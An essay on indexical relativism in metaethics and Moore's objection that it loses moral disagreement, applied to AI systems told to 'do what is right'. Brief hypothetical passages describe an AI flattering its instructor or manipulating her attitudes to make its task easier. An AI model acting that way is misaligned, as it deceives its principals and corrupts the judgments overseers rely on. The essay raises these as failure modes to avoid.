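# The lost-disagreement objection to speaker-relative moral instructions for AI

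## What "do what is right" says if "right" depends on the speaker

In metaethics, the study of what moral words mean and what could make moral claims true, indexical relativism is the view that the property "right" picks out depends on who is speaking, much as the reference of "I" or "here" does. The view matters to AI developers because they might instruct an AI to "do what is right". Suppose two developers, Ana and Ben, each sincerely type that sentence to a separate AI. They have given the same instruction if "right" names one property whoever uses it, but different instructions if indexical relativism is true and their moral standards differ.

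Philosophers since G. E. Moore have objected that the view makes moral disagreement disappear, since Ana can call an act right, Ben can call it wrong, and both can be speaking truly. This objection is about speakers rather than the AIs they instruct. An AI's moral target, as used here, is the content it actually pursues when it follows a moral instruction. Establishing whether Ana and Ben disagree does not automatically establish whether their AIs have the same moral target, or vice versa.

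### Bostrom's "moral rightness" proposal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom seriously considered a version of Ana's instruction in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far exceed people in nearly every kind of thinking. Under his "moral rightness" proposal, the builders give such a machine the goal of doing what is morally right and leave it to find out which acts those are. *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2014), explains that the machine might succeed where humans have so far failed, work out what is objectively right, and then adopt the result as its own values. Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for schemes like this, in which the builders specify a way of arriving at values instead of the values themselves.

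The proposal is appealing because the builders need not know the answer to any moral question. Their instruction still has to mean something, however. According to a summary of *Superintelligence*, chapter 13 (2020), on the blog Productivity Readers, the machine would use its general grasp of natural language to work out what people mean by "morally right". It must then find the acts that have the property those words refer to. Superhuman intelligence helps with both tasks, but it cannot change what the words refer to. If "morally right" refers to one property when Ana says it and another when Ben does, even a perfect interpreter will find two properties.

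Bostrom saw that the search might fail. Katja Grace (2015) writes in *Superintelligence 24*, her notes for a reading group on the book, that the proposal requires moral realism, the view that there are moral facts for the machine to find. She adds that the builders could tell the machine to check that first and do something else if realism is false. Sylvie Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, quotes Bostrom as saying that the fallback applies if there are "no suitable non-relative truths about moral rightness". The machine should then shut itself down or turn to "coherent extrapolated volition", the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together.

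### One rule, two properties

James Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, sets out indexical relativism with tools that David Kaplan developed for words like "I". The sentence "I live in New York" is about whoever says it, so it can be true when a New Yorker says it and false when a Parisian does. Every competent speaker knows the constant rule that "I" refers to whoever is speaking. Kaplan calls this rule the word's character. The sentence's content is what it expresses on a particular occasion, which changes with the speaker.

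For moral words the relevant part of the context is the speaker's moral system, meaning the standards that fix which acts that speaker's "right" and "wrong" apply to. Dreier treats a moral system as a formal object and not as a state of mind, although a speaker's states of mind determine which system is theirs. It assigns to each moral word an intension: for every possible world, that is, every complete way things might have been, the set of acts the word applies to there. The character of "right" is then a function that takes a speaker and returns a property:

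right(speaker) = the property that the speaker's moral system assigns to "right"

Suppose Ana is a utilitarian, and Ben cares about happiness too but rules out deception. Then:

right(Ana) = producing at least as much happiness as any available alternative

right(Ben) = deceiving nobody, and producing at least as much happiness as any available alternative that deceives nobody

"Right" expresses the same function whether Ana or Ben says it, but the function takes the speaker as input, so it gives a different property for each of them. The two properties overlap a good deal, and the two AIs might behave identically on most days. But suppose a dying patient asks either AI a question to which a kind lie would spread more happiness than the truth. Ana's AI would lie and Ben's would not, and each would be following its instruction exactly.

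Dreier's example is Alastair, a committed utilitarian who would remain one if he knew all the natural facts and had brought his principles and particular judgments into balance. When Alastair says that imprisoning a person we know to be innocent is sometimes permissible, he ascribes to the imprisonment the property of being among the happiness-maximising alternatives. Anyone could describe that property without using moral words, and the moral quality belongs to how Alastair talks and thinks about it.

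Alastair is not talking about himself. As Jussi Suikkanen explains in *Subjectivism, Relativism and Contextualism*, the speaker's attitudes determine which property the word refers to, but they are not part of what the speaker says. Suikkanen imagines a utilitarian, Peter, and a virtue ethicist, Julia, who both say "eating meat is wrong". Peter is claiming that eating meat does not maximise happiness, and Julia is claiming that fully virtuous people would not do it. Neither claim is about the person making it. This difference matters a great deal for Ana's machine, which aims at happiness and not at Ana's approval. A machine that aimed at her approval could succeed by flattering her, or by manipulating her until she approved of whatever it did.

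It is unclear whether Bostrom's fallback clause would apply if this view were true. Dreier accepts that indexical relativism leaves no distinctively moral properties or facts, only ordinary ones that people pick out in a moral way, much as "it rained yesterday" picks out a fact that could also be stated with a calendar date. But Ana's sentence is only about whether an act maximises happiness, which is a non-relative truth, so her machine could still follow the instruction. On the other hand, "morally right" doesn't refer to a single property for every speaker, and Bostrom's word "suitable" probably requires that it does. The machine would follow Ana's standards if it carried on, and would either stop or serve the extrapolated wishes of humanity if it fell back. Builders who used the clause would have to say which they meant.

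The machine must also keep track of who said "right". A listener who wants to pass on Ana's remark "I live in New York" cannot just repeat it, and has to say "Ana lives in New York". Similarly, if an AI adopted Ana's "right" as its own word, then on this view the word would refer to whatever the AI's own standards favour, if it has any. Suikkanen describes a related family of theories on which what is right depends on the standards of the person acting, so that whether it would be wrong for Andrew to carry a concealed handgun depends on the attitudes of Andrew or his community. On such a theory, Ana would be telling the machine to do what its own standards already favour, which adds nothing to its training and is presumably less than she wanted.

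### The argument from motivation

The main reason for holding the view comes from human moral motivation. People who sincerely judge that they ought to keep a promise usually feel some pull towards keeping it, and someone who says "yes, it's the right thing to do" but feels no pull at all seems not quite to mean it. Internalism is the thesis that this link is part of what moral judgment is. In *Internalism and Speaker Relativism* (1990), Dreier argued that if accepting a moral judgment logically requires having a motivating reason, an account of what it is to accept one has to explain why. He argued that speaker relativism, his name at the time for this position, explains it best, because your use of "wrong" picks out, by its meaning, a property of acts that you disapprove of.

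A cruder theory, simple subjectivism, can explain why true moral judgments motivate people but has trouble with false ones. On this theory, "lying is wrong" just means "I disapprove of lying", and people who disapprove of lying tend to avoid it. Suikkanen credits Dreier with the objection that people can be mistaken about their own attitudes. Someone who mistakenly reports disapproving of lying has, on this theory, made a moral judgment with no motive behind it. Yet false moral judgments motivate people just as reliably as true ones.

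Indexical relativism avoids that problem but appears to face a worse one. The content of Ana's judgment is only that some act maximises happiness, and plenty of people can believe that without caring. Dreier replies that a person can think of the same content in two ways. John Perry's example of a supermarket shopper with a leaky bag of sugar, which Dreier borrows for a related purpose, shows how. The shopper's thoughts "that shopper has a leaky bag" and "I'm the one with the leaky bag" may concern the same person and the same bag, but the second changes what the shopper does next. Similarly, to think of an act as right is to think of its property by way of a rule that identifies the property from one's own motivating attitudes. Someone who understood the rule but lacked the attitudes would hesitate to call an act right.

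That is a good explanation of a link that needs explaining, but it supports indexical relativism only to the extent that internalism is true, and Dreier concedes in a note that the truth in internalism is more complicated than the slogan. Expressivism, a rival theory, holds that moral sentences express plans or attitudes and do not state facts. It also explains the link, and Dreier grants that it is well designed to do so. Some philosophers prefer indexical relativism for other reasons. It needs no mysterious non-natural properties, and it gives moral sentences ordinary truth conditions, so "if lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong" works like any other conditional, whereas expressivists need a special theory for it.

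This explanation applies to Ana because her attitudes lie behind her use of "right", but it doesn't give her AI a motive. If the AI learns which property her "right" refers to, it has learned a fact about happiness in the bland form, which leaves many people unmoved. Any motive to act on that fact has to come from how its builders made it.

### Whose standards, and in what condition

So far Ana's standards have been the ones she holds as she types. This simple version of the view has an awkward result. If Ana approves of a policy only because she has misread a table of figures, her mistake helps determine what her "right" refers to. Idealised versions instead use the standards she would have if she were better informed, more coherent and more imaginative. Richard Brandt once proposed something like this. According to Gilbert Harman's *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978), Brandt took "it would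 be wrong to do X" to mean that the speaker, if "normal, impartial, and fully informed", would feel obligated not to do X. Brandt later dropped the suggestion.

Writers on AI call the idealised wish an extrapolated volition. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives the example of a friend who asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator. There is none, but there is lemonade, and you bring that because you think your friend would ask for it if they knew what was there. You have acted on a model of your friend's mind with better information added. You could also model what your friend would want if they had more time to weigh moral arguments or knew themselves better.

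Idealising Ana's standards lets her be wrong about what is right in her own sense of the word, which seems a clear gain. It also gives her machine something to investigate, much as Bostrom wanted. But it does not guarantee that her idealised standards match Ben's. Dreier stipulates that Alastair is still a utilitarian after all possible reflection, and the view allows someone else to reflect just as well and end up with different standards.

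"Right" can be relative to the speaker's own moral system (a speaker reading) or to the standards of a group that contains the speaker, such as a lab or humanity (a group reading). In *Contextualism, Moral Disagreement, and Proposition Clouds*, Suikkanen contrasts these as "my moral system" and "our moral system". Ordinary indexicals can also be read broadly, as when two people in different chairs both use "here" for the room. Group readings can also be simple or idealised, and coherent extrapolated volition is close to a group reading that takes humanity as the group and idealises as far as possible.

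If the group is humanity, Ana and Ben have given their machines the same instruction after all. If the group is the lab and they work for different labs, they may not have. The sentence alone does not settle which group is meant, because people belong to many groups at once. Suikkanen borrows a case from Russ Shafer-Landau about a young woman in France whose family tried to force her to undergo a clitoridectomy. She escaped and later won a lawsuit against them. When she says "what they are doing to me is wrong", she speaks as a member of both French society and an Algerian immigrant community. Her sentence is true by French standards but might be false by those of the immigrant community. Stipulating that the larger group always counts, or the smaller, would let a rule about word meaning decide whether the family did wrong, which is a moral question if anything is. Ana belongs to a lab, a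 profession, a country and a species. A stipulation about which of these groups her "right" refers to would likewise decide how her machine treats the dying patient.

Harman's comparison with "tall" suggests a less strict approach, in which Ana could name the standards she means. George can be tall for a man but not tall for a basketball player, and it makes no sense to ask whether he is simply tall. A speaker can even invoke standards without sharing them, as when someone tells a Christian to turn the other cheek and then announces their own plan to strike back. But if Ana named the standards, she would have to choose them herself, and "do what is right" would no longer be her whole instruction.

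### When the speaker's standards change

If "right" meant whatever Ana currently favours, her machine could make its task easier by changing what she favours, through argument or other means. More generally, as Yudkowsky warns in *Morality as Fixed Computation*, on a theory that ties "right" to our decisions "anything we decided would thereby become right". Indexical relativists answer that the reference of "right" is rigid, so the speaker's actual attitudes fix it for every possible situation. Suikkanen's example is boiling newborn babies alive. Suppose a speaker's actual attitudes make "wrong" refer to failing to maximise happiness, and imagine a world in which that same speaker has no objection to boiling babies. To ask whether the practice is wrong in that world is to ask whether it fails to maximise happiness there, and it still does, whatever the speaker's attitudes are in that world.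 In terms of the function, the input is Ana as she actually is, and the resulting property applies across every possible situation. A function that took as its input Ana as she would be in each situation would be a different rule.

Suikkanen's point concerns what would be true if attitudes had been different. The same treatment covers attitudes that change later, provided the machine reads what Ana typed as a single utterance made on a certain date. In an order given on Monday to finish a job "today", the word still refers to Monday when the order is read on Tuesday. If the machine instead reread her sentence each morning as a new order from Ana as she was that morning, it would again have something to gain by changing her mind.

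Rigidity ties the target to Ana's standards as they were when she typed the instruction, including their faults. If they were callous, the target stays callous however much she improves afterwards, although an idealised reading softens this by fixing the target to what those standards would have become with better information and more thought. The target also stays fixed when the change in her standards is entirely welcome. Suppose Ana talks with Ben for a year and comes to agree with him that one must never deceive. From then on her "right" and his refer to the same property, but her machine keeps telling kind lies to the dying until she types the sentence again.

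## Moore's case of two people judging one act

During the year before Ben persuaded Ana, the two thought they were arguing about whether deception is ever right. If indexical relativism is true, neither denied anything the other said. G. E. Moore thought any theory of moral words that implies this must be false.

### Sugar and Cambridge

In *The Objectivity of Moral Judgements* (1912), the third chapter of *Ethics*, Moore considers a form of simple subjectivism in which people who call an act right are only reporting their own feelings about it. Anyone who really has the feeling would be speaking truly. People often have opposite feelings about the same act, so the same act would often be both right and wrong. Some people are willing to accept this result. Moore's "absolutely fatal" objection is that the theory also misdescribes what people are thinking when they judge an act.

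Suppose one man says "This action is right" and another answers "No, it is not right". On this theory, they contradict each other no more than if one had said "I like sugar" and the other "I don't like sugar". Both remarks about sugar can be true, and the men do not differ in opinion. The theory therefore implies that no two people ever differ in opinion about whether an act is right. Moore thinks they plainly sometimes do, because sometimes one person thinks an act has a certain predicate and the other thinks it lacks it.

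Moore takes his argument to rule out only the claim that people who call an act right are talking about nothing but their feeling towards it. He allows that people may judge an act right only when, and only because, they have a certain feeling about it, and that every act that arouses the feeling may really be right. So the argument as it stands does not count against indexical relativism, on which Ana's attitudes determine what "right" refers to but are not what she is talking about.

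Moore's restatement in *The Nature of Moral Philosophy* (1922) comes closer. Moore argues there against Edward Westermarck, who held that calling an act wrong means saying that acts of its kind tend to make the speaker indignant. Moore replies that "wrong" would then change its meaning from speaker to speaker, just as "I" changes the person it stands for. If I say "I came from Cambridge to-day" and you say that you did not, we have not disagreed. People who believe they differ over a moral question would be as grossly mistaken as someone who thought those two remarks conflicted, which Moore finds hardly possible. Moore had earlier treated the objection as fatal, but now called it "very serious" and did not think any of the arguments against Westermarck quite conclusive.

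Moore also questioned how Westermarck could call some moral beliefs more refined than others. Suppose A believes in a duty to do good to enemies and B does not. Westermarck could not say that A's belief is true and B's false, since each may be a true report of its owner's feelings. On his theory, "A's morality is higher" could only mean "A's morality is mine". Berit Brogaard (2008), in *Moral Contextualism and Moral Relativism*, finds a similar difficulty in later theories. If a speaker's standards fix what "correct" means in moral matters, "my moral standards are correct" is trivially true for everyone who says it. Idealised versions of indexical relativism do somewhat better, because on them Ana's present standards can be mistaken. But she can still call Ben's idealised standards worse than hers only by her own standards.

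### The argument in premises

Adapted to indexical relativism, Moore's argument runs:

1. Some speakers whose moral standards differ disagree when one of them calls an act right and the other calls it not right.
2. Two speakers disagree in this way only if one denies of the act the same property that the other ascribes to it.
3. If the property "right" refers to depends on who is speaking, then speakers whose standards differ ascribe and deny different properties.
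4. So the property "right" refers to does not depend on who is speaking.

Moore's argument did not require the two people to have different moral standards. If everyone reports only their own feelings, even two people with exactly the same feelings are talking about different people, so they cannot contradict each other. Under indexical relativism, however, two utilitarians use "right" for the same property and can contradict each other about whether an act has it. The argument against indexical relativism therefore has to be about people whose standards differ.

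The conclusion follows from the premises, so an indexical relativist has to reject one of them. They could reject premise 1 by arguing that people with different standards disagree less often than they seem to. They could support this with surveys suggesting that ordinary people do not always think one side must be mistaken, or by arguing that one party has misjudged what their own standards favour.

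Critics have usually attacked premise 2. According to Stephen Finlay's *Disagreement Lost and Found*, relativists since at least Harman's work of 1996 have looked for the disagreement outside what the two speakers assert, for example in a clash of attitudes towards the act or a dispute about how to use the word. Expressivists also reject premise 2, though they accept the conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Moore conceded late in life, in 1942, that C. L. Stevenson's theory, on which moral judgments express feelings without reporting them, had as good a claim to be true as Moore's own. He soon returned to his earlier position and could not imagine why he had made the concession.

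Truth relativists can accept all the premises. They agree that "right" contributes the same thing to what is said, whoever uses it, and hold that the truth of what is said varies with the standards used to assess it.

The remaining premise, premise 3, seems safe but is not quite a truism, because a word's reference can depend on context and still be the same for everyone in a conversation. If "right" works like that, Ana and Ben could have different standards and still be talking about the same property.

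Few philosophers expect any of these replies to succeed. Finlay, who defends a view of this kind, informally polled the audience at a metaethics workshop in 2016. He estimated that fewer than 5% of respondents had any sympathy for the idea that different speakers use the same moral sentences to say different things.

### Iraq, Colorado and a tax form

Dreier gives the modern version of Moore's case. In it, he says "Withdrawing from Iraq is not wrong" and Alastair says "Withdrawing from Iraq is wrong". Dreier treats their disagreement as a piece of data. At the very least they intend to disagree, and it isn't plausible that they have both tried and failed. But the two have different moral systems, so if indexical relativism is true, Alastair has ascribed one property to the withdrawal and Dreier has denied that it has a different one.

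Suppose instead that Dreier says "I do not live in Colorado" and Alastair says "I live in Colorado". As with Iraq, one sentence looks like the negation of the other. But the two don't disagree, because each is talking about himself. If "wrong" worked like "I", the exchange about Iraq should also stop seeming like a disagreement once we noticed who was speaking.

Brogaard sharpens the contrast by adding the words "I disagree". If John says "I am hungry" and Mary replies "I disagree. I am not hungry at all", she seems to misunderstand the word "I". But if John says that female infibulation, a form of genital cutting, is wrong, and Mary says she disagrees, nobody doubts that she understands "wrong". People often follow rules of language they cannot state, as an indexical relativist could point out, but they notice Mary's mistake about hunger immediately, and it is odd that they should never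 notice the same mistake about right and wrong.

The same difficulty arises when people report their disputes. In another of Dreier's examples, he telephones his wife, Johanna, to ask where her W2, an American income tax form, is. She says she is sure it's "not here", and he concludes that it must be "here". He cannot sum up by saying that he thinks the form is here but Johanna thinks it is not here, because his "here" refers to the place he is calling from, and she has expressed no such opinion about that place. The sentence "I think the invasion was wrong, but he thinks it is not wrong" has the same problem on indexical relativism, because both uses of "wrong" refer to the property that the speaker's own moral system assigns to the word. The speaker therefore attributes to the other man a belief about that property that he may not hold. He may even agree that the invasion had that property.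 The speaker would have to put the other man's "not wrong" in quotation marks to report him accurately.

People report moral disputes in this way, and their reports seem accurate. Gunnar Björnsson and Finlay tried to show that a theory on which "ought" depends on context can handle reports of disagreement within and between conversations. Robin McKenna, in *Disagreeing about 'ought'*, argues that their theory cannot.

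Brogaard compares these reports with reports about height, and the comparison counts against Harman's suggestion that moral words are like "tall". Suppose John calls Michael Jordan tall, meaning tall for a man, while we are discussing basketball players. We might add that John does not think Jordan is tall for a basketball player, but we would not say "John believes Jordan is tall, but he is mistaken". Mary, however, could well say "John believes infibulation is all right, but he is mistaken". Similarly, if John once called infibulation wrong and has since changed his mind, he will probably say "I was mistaken". He won't say that he was right by the standards he had then, although indexical relativism implies that he may have been.

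One of Moore's complaints, that the same act would be both right and wrong, does not apply to indexical relativism. Moore reasoned that if a man's judgment "this is right" is true, the act really is right. Dreier points out in a note that this step is invalid for indexicals. Churchill once said "I cannot forecast to you the action of Russia", and whether that was true doesn't depend on whether you or I can forecast it. Similarly, Dreier can grant that Alastair spoke truly in saying "withdrawing is wrong" without concluding that withdrawing is wrong. Indexical relativists can therefore keep the principle that no act is both right and wrong, but they have trouble preserving the disagreement between the two people.

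### Sharing a context

Dreier mentions one defence in which the speakers' claims still share a content. Two people in different rooms can disagree about whether some lost keys are "here" if both use the word to mean the house. Perhaps conversations about morality likewise fix a shared set of standards, even when the speakers' own standards differ.

This works for "here" because a larger place contains both rooms, and the keys are either in it or not. It is much harder to say what would contain two sets of moral standards. Suppose withdrawing from Iraq is wrong by Alastair's standards and not by Dreier's, and that both know all the relevant facts. If their shared "wrong" means wrong by both sets of standards, Alastair's claim is false simply because Dreier's standards now count too. If it means wrong by either set, Alastair's claim is true simply because his own standards count. If it refers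 only to what the two sets agree on, it gives no answer about Iraq, the one act they are discussing. Dreier declines to defend indexical relativism in the paper and expects part of the problem to remain after all the available defences.

### Sharing standards

Another defence starts with speakers who share the same standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) credits Harman and Dan López de Sa with the point that if I call an act right by our shared standards and you reject my claim, our beliefs are incompatible. Many moral disputes are probably like this. Two utilitarians who argue about withdrawing from Iraq disagree about how it would affect people's happiness, and at most one of them is correct.

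Harman and Dreier both make shared attitudes part of the meaning of moral words. In Harman's version, as Brogaard describes it, "ought" relates an agent, a course of action, some considerations, and motivating attitudes that the speaker shares with the intended audience. "Jane ought to return the book she borrowed" then means roughly that, given her promise and supposing she has the attitudes we share, the best reasons support her returning it. When you and I talk to each other, "we" includes both of us, so we can contradict each other about Jane.

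Brogaard has two objections. First, if Mary overhears John but is not part of his intended audience, she may not share the attitudes he has in common with that audience, and then their disagreement is lost again. Second, if John and Mary do express the same proposition, they must be following the same moral code, so any genuine disagreement between them has to be about non-moral facts. This can explain the dispute between the two utilitarians, but not one between people who agree about every consequence of an act and still argue about whether it is wrong.

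A group's standards could also replace the speaker's. In both works, Moore considered a version of this that uses feelings instead of standards. If "wrong" is about the feelings of the speaker's society, two people can contradict each other about what is wrong only if they belong to the same society. Moore found that almost as hard to accept as the loss of all moral disagreement. David Velleman's *Foundations for Moral Relativism* gives an example. The Kikuyu say there is nothing wrong with female circumcision, and the Mbuti say there is. A relativist can hold that both speak truly, each about what is wrong for their own people, though the two groups still differ over how to treat young women.

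Moore also saw that widening the group to all mankind would restore the disagreement, since A would be saying that everyone disapproves of the act and B that not everyone does. But people call acts wrong while knowing that some of mankind approve of them, so this reading makes many ordinary moral claims obviously false. An idealised group reading avoids this objection because it does not depend on what people approve of now. However, if well-informed and reflective people would still end up with different standards, "right" would have no single set of standards to refer to.

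Whether two people's moral attitudes would still differ after all possible reflection is partly an empirical question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Brandt's 1954 study of the Hopi, whose basic moral attitudes differed from those of white Americans in ways that Brandt thought differences in factual belief could not explain. Other philosophers have cited psychologists' work on why white Americans in the South are more likely than those in the North to accept a violent response to a minor insult. This evidence is tentative, since more systematic reflection might remove either difference. But Moore's argument does not depend on it. Indexical relativism is a theory of what moral words mean, so it must also make sense of imaginary speakers, including two who still differ after such reflection.

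### One standard for a conversation

Some newer theories let speakers work out the standards as they talk. Alex Silk's *Normative Language in Context* (2019) treats disagreement and reports of what people think as two central challenges for theories on which moral words depend on context. On Silk's account, people who use words like "ought" jointly manage a system of norms that changes during the conversation.

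This is a realistic picture of many conversations, but it doesn't give Dreier and Alastair a shared property to argue about when they most need one. If the norms they have jointly accepted already condemn withdrawing from Iraq, Dreier has just lost track of what they agreed. If the norms don't yet settle the matter, neither speaker can be correctly reporting what the norms require. They could still disagree about which norms to adopt, but that would be a different kind of disagreement, and relying on it means rejecting premise 2 instead of premise 3.

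People also disagree without ever having a conversation. In Finlay's example, Jeremy tells John that one ought not to tell the truth to axe-wielding maniacs, while Immanuel, somewhere else, tells Gottfried that one ought to. Jeremy and Immanuel disagree about what to do, though they have never spoken. Finlay uses this example to argue against theories that turn moral disputes into disputes about how to talk, but it is equally a problem for anyone who relies on a conversation to supply a common standard.

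In *Metaethical Contextualism and the Problem of Disagreement*, Bradley Loveall (2018) explains how two speakers can disagree without a common standard. Jessica believes that right and wrong depend on God's commands, and says that abortion is always wrong. Sarah, a utilitarian, denies it. On the usual relativist account, Jessica's claim is true if divine command theory forbids abortion, and Sarah's is true if utilitarianism sometimes permits it, so both may be right. Loveall proposes that when both speakers believe their norms are objectively true, that belief becomes part of what they assert. Jessica's claim then also requires divine command theory to be true, and Sarah's also requires utilitarianism to be true. The two theories cannot both be true, so at least one of the women is wrong.

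I think this is the best of the shared-conflict replies for people like Jessica and Sarah, but it has two weaknesses. Loveall assumes only that many people believe some moral theory is objectively true, not that any is. If none is, both women have said something false, and a theory meant to let ordinary moral claims be true makes a great many of them false. The proposal also doesn't help with people who hold different standards without thinking them objectively true. For them, Loveall keeps the usual account, on which both may be right.

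### Ana and Ben on deceiving a user

Suppose a man asks an AI where his former partner is staying and makes clear that he intends to kill her. He will find her if the AI refuses to answer, but a false address would give her time to escape. Ana says giving the false address is right, and Ben says it is not. They agree on all these facts, and they also agree that the lie would lead to more happiness than anything else the AI could do.

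By the standards they started with, Ana has said that no available alternative would produce more happiness than the false address, which is true. Ben's "right" also rules out deception, and the lie deceives the man, so his denial is true too. Each can accept everything the other has asserted without changing their own claim. But they have obviously not settled whether the AI should lie.

A factual mistake cannot explain the dispute, since neither person has made one. Taking "right" to refer to the standards of their lab does not explain it either. If they work for the same lab and its standards forbid all deception, Ana is mistaken in the way that someone can be mistaken about the staff handbook. But she may know the handbook by heart and think it is wrong on this point. If they work for different labs with different standards, both may again be speaking truly.

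The choice of reply also affects what their AIs do. A reply that found a shared property for Ana and Ben would also give both AIs the same target. Rejecting premise 2 makes the disagreement real but leaves the AIs with different instructions, so Ana's AI gives the man a false address and Ben's refuses to answer.

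## Judgments about speakers from different planets

Ana and Ben share a language, a profession and most of their moral opinions, so it is not surprising that they seem to disagree. But Moore's argument should work for any two people whose standards differ, even if they have little in common. It also implies that the two cannot both be right. Philosophers have tested these assumptions on imaginary speakers from other planets, and some have asked members of the public about similar cases.

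### Moral Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the liquid people there call "water" is a different compound, XYZ. On the usual view, "water" refers to H2O when we say it and to XYZ when they do. So if we say "water is H2O" and they say "water is not H2O", we don't contradict each other.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted the story to moral words. R. M. Hare had earlier made similar use of a story about a missionary among cannibals. Horgan and Timmons were arguing against Richard Boyd, a moral realist who held that "good" and "right" refer to things in the same way "water" does. On Boyd's theory, a word refers to the property that causally regulates its use. This is roughly the property whose influence on speakers tends, over time, to make what they say using the word approximately true of that property. People who talk about water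 are mostly responding to H2O, and they correct their mistakes by examining it or asking experts. If some natural property guides human use of "right" in a similar way, then "right" refers to that property.

In *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, Horgan and Timmons (1996) grant for the sake of argument that ideal reflection would lead all humans to one moral theory, one that judges acts by their consequences. They then imagine Martians who have institutions much like ours but whose ideal reflection would lead them to a theory based on duties. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* describes a more concrete version. On Earth, the property that regulates the use of "good" is maximising net happiness. On Moral Twin Earth, people apply "good" to options they can will as a universal law, and resent anyone who chooses otherwise. The word plays the same part in decisions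 and feelings on both planets.

If "right" worked like "water", a human who called a kind lie right and a Martian who called it wrong would mean different things by their words and would not really disagree. Horgan and Timmons think this is clearly wrong. If the two peoples met, learned each other's languages and began to live and trade together, they would surely translate each other's moral words and argue about morality. Horgan and Timmons call a theory chauvinistic if it ties a word's meaning so closely to one group's way of using it that real disagreements with other groups disappear.

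Boyd was not a relativist, but Horgan and Timmons think relativist theories of moral language are chauvinistic for the same reason as his. Indexical relativists have one advantage over Boyd, which is that on their view the human and Martian words share a character, so each people can translate the other's "right" as easily as we translate a foreigner's "I". But even with a shared character, the two speakers don't contradict each other when one says an act is right and the other says it isn't.

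The same problem can arise between speakers from the same planet. Horgan and Timmons quote Putnam's account of a dispute with his colleague Robert Nozick, who held that all government spending on welfare is morally impermissible. Both men had thought hard about their principles and knew the relevant facts, and it seems unlikely that more reflection would have led them to agree. If different properties regulated their uses of "impermissible", Boyd's theory implies that they were not disagreeing about welfare.

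Horgan and Timmons treat these verdicts as evidence about meaning, as linguists treat speakers' sense of which sentences are grammatical. Such evidence can be powerful, but it can also mislead. The verdict about "water" can be tested too. Wisdom (2021) says in *A dose of reality for moral twin earth* that the argument assumes all competent speakers treat words like "water" as rigid, and that nobody had tested this assumption for nearly thirty years.

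### Disagreement without a shared meaning

*Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) discusses several critics who recommend accepting that people on the two planets do not disagree, despite the intuition that they do. Jorn Sonderholm instead tried to show that the intuition is unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons defended it in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. An indexical relativist who denied the disagreement would be rejecting premise 1 of Moore's argument, that speakers with different standards sometimes disagree. This might be tolerable when the speakers are Martians, but it is much harder to accept when they are Putnam and Nozick.

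Elliott and Isserow (2024), in *Moral Kombat*, think the speakers probably do disagree, but deny that disagreeing requires them to mean the same thing. They defend analytic naturalism, on which a moral word gets its meaning from its role in a community's everyday moral theory and refers to whatever natural property best fills that role. In their version of the case, Sonya, from Earthrealm, says "Giving to charity is obligatory" and Kano, from Outworld, says it is not. Their communities' moral theories are similar, but differ enough that "obligatory" refers to a different property in each. Sonya's claim is true if giving to charity has one property, and Kano's is true if it lacks the other, so both can be true.

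Elliott and Isserow reply that whether two people disagree depends on their attitudes, not on the propositions they assert. They also describe a contrasting case in which Outworlders call an act "right" only if it involves vigorous exercise, and say that regularly doing what is "obligatory" helps people lose fat and live longer. We would be inclined to think that Kano was talking about fitness and that the dispute with Sonya was merely verbal. The impression of a real moral disagreement therefore depends partly on "right" having a similar role in both communities.

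Horgan and Timmons could agree with all of this and add that having a similar role gives the two words the same meaning. We can't tell from the exercise case which explanation is right. It would help to know whether people who think two such speakers disagree also think that one of them must be mistaken. They should think so if the speakers mean the same thing, but on Elliott and Isserow's account people can think the speakers disagree without thinking that one must be mistaken.

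### Whether one speaker must be wrong

Early surveys seemed to support Moore. In a 2004 study by Shaun Nichols, two people argued about whether it is okay to hit people just because you feel like it. About 78% of participants said that one was right and the other wrong. Sarkissian, Park and colleagues suspected in *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011) that such answers depend on whom participants have in mind. If one person says that January is a winter month and another says it is not, we will probably think one of them is wrong if we picture two Americans, but not if we picture an American and an Australian.

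"Folk Moral Relativism" reports a study in which 223 students at Baruch College in New York read about two acts. Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive, and Dylan tests a new knife by stabbing a passerby at random. In each case, a classmate thinks the act is wrong and another person thinks it is permissible. For one group of students, the other person was Sam, an ordinary student at their college. For a second group, it was a Mamilon, a member of an isolated warrior tribe in the Amazon. For the third, it was a Pentar, an extraterrestrial with no interest in friendship or love, whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. The students rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that at least one of the two people judging the act must be wrong. The average was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar.

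Nichols had also told participants that the speakers came from different cultures, so merely mentioning culture may not be enough to change people's judgments. Sarkissian and colleagues deliberately described the other way of life vividly.

The researchers ran five more studies to rule out other explanations. In one, 151 students in Singapore showed the same pattern, though it was much weaker, which counts against the explanation that American students just think it rude to condemn other cultures. When 61 students in Charleston saw all three cases side by side, they still gave different answers, averaging 5.2, 4.3 and 3.7. Another study, of 118 students, varied whether the killer and the stabber were American or Algerian. This made no overall difference, but the identity of the judge did. That result fits better with theories on which the judge's standards matter than with theories on which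 the standards of the person acting matter.

Students were more relativist about morality than about facts. In a study of 88 students at Duke University, the average rating was 3.3 when a classmate and a Mamilon disagreed about moral cases, such as robbing the Red Cross to pay for a holiday. It was 5.5 when they disagreed about facts, such as whether Napoleon rode into battle on a horse or flew there in a helicopter. A last study, with 90 students, checked whether people were just being charitable about the Mamilon's reasons. Agreement that at least one belief must be incorrect averaged 2.9 for moral cases and 4.7 for factual ones. Agreement that at least one judge must lack a good reason was higher for moral cases, at 4.4, than for factual ones, at 3.0.

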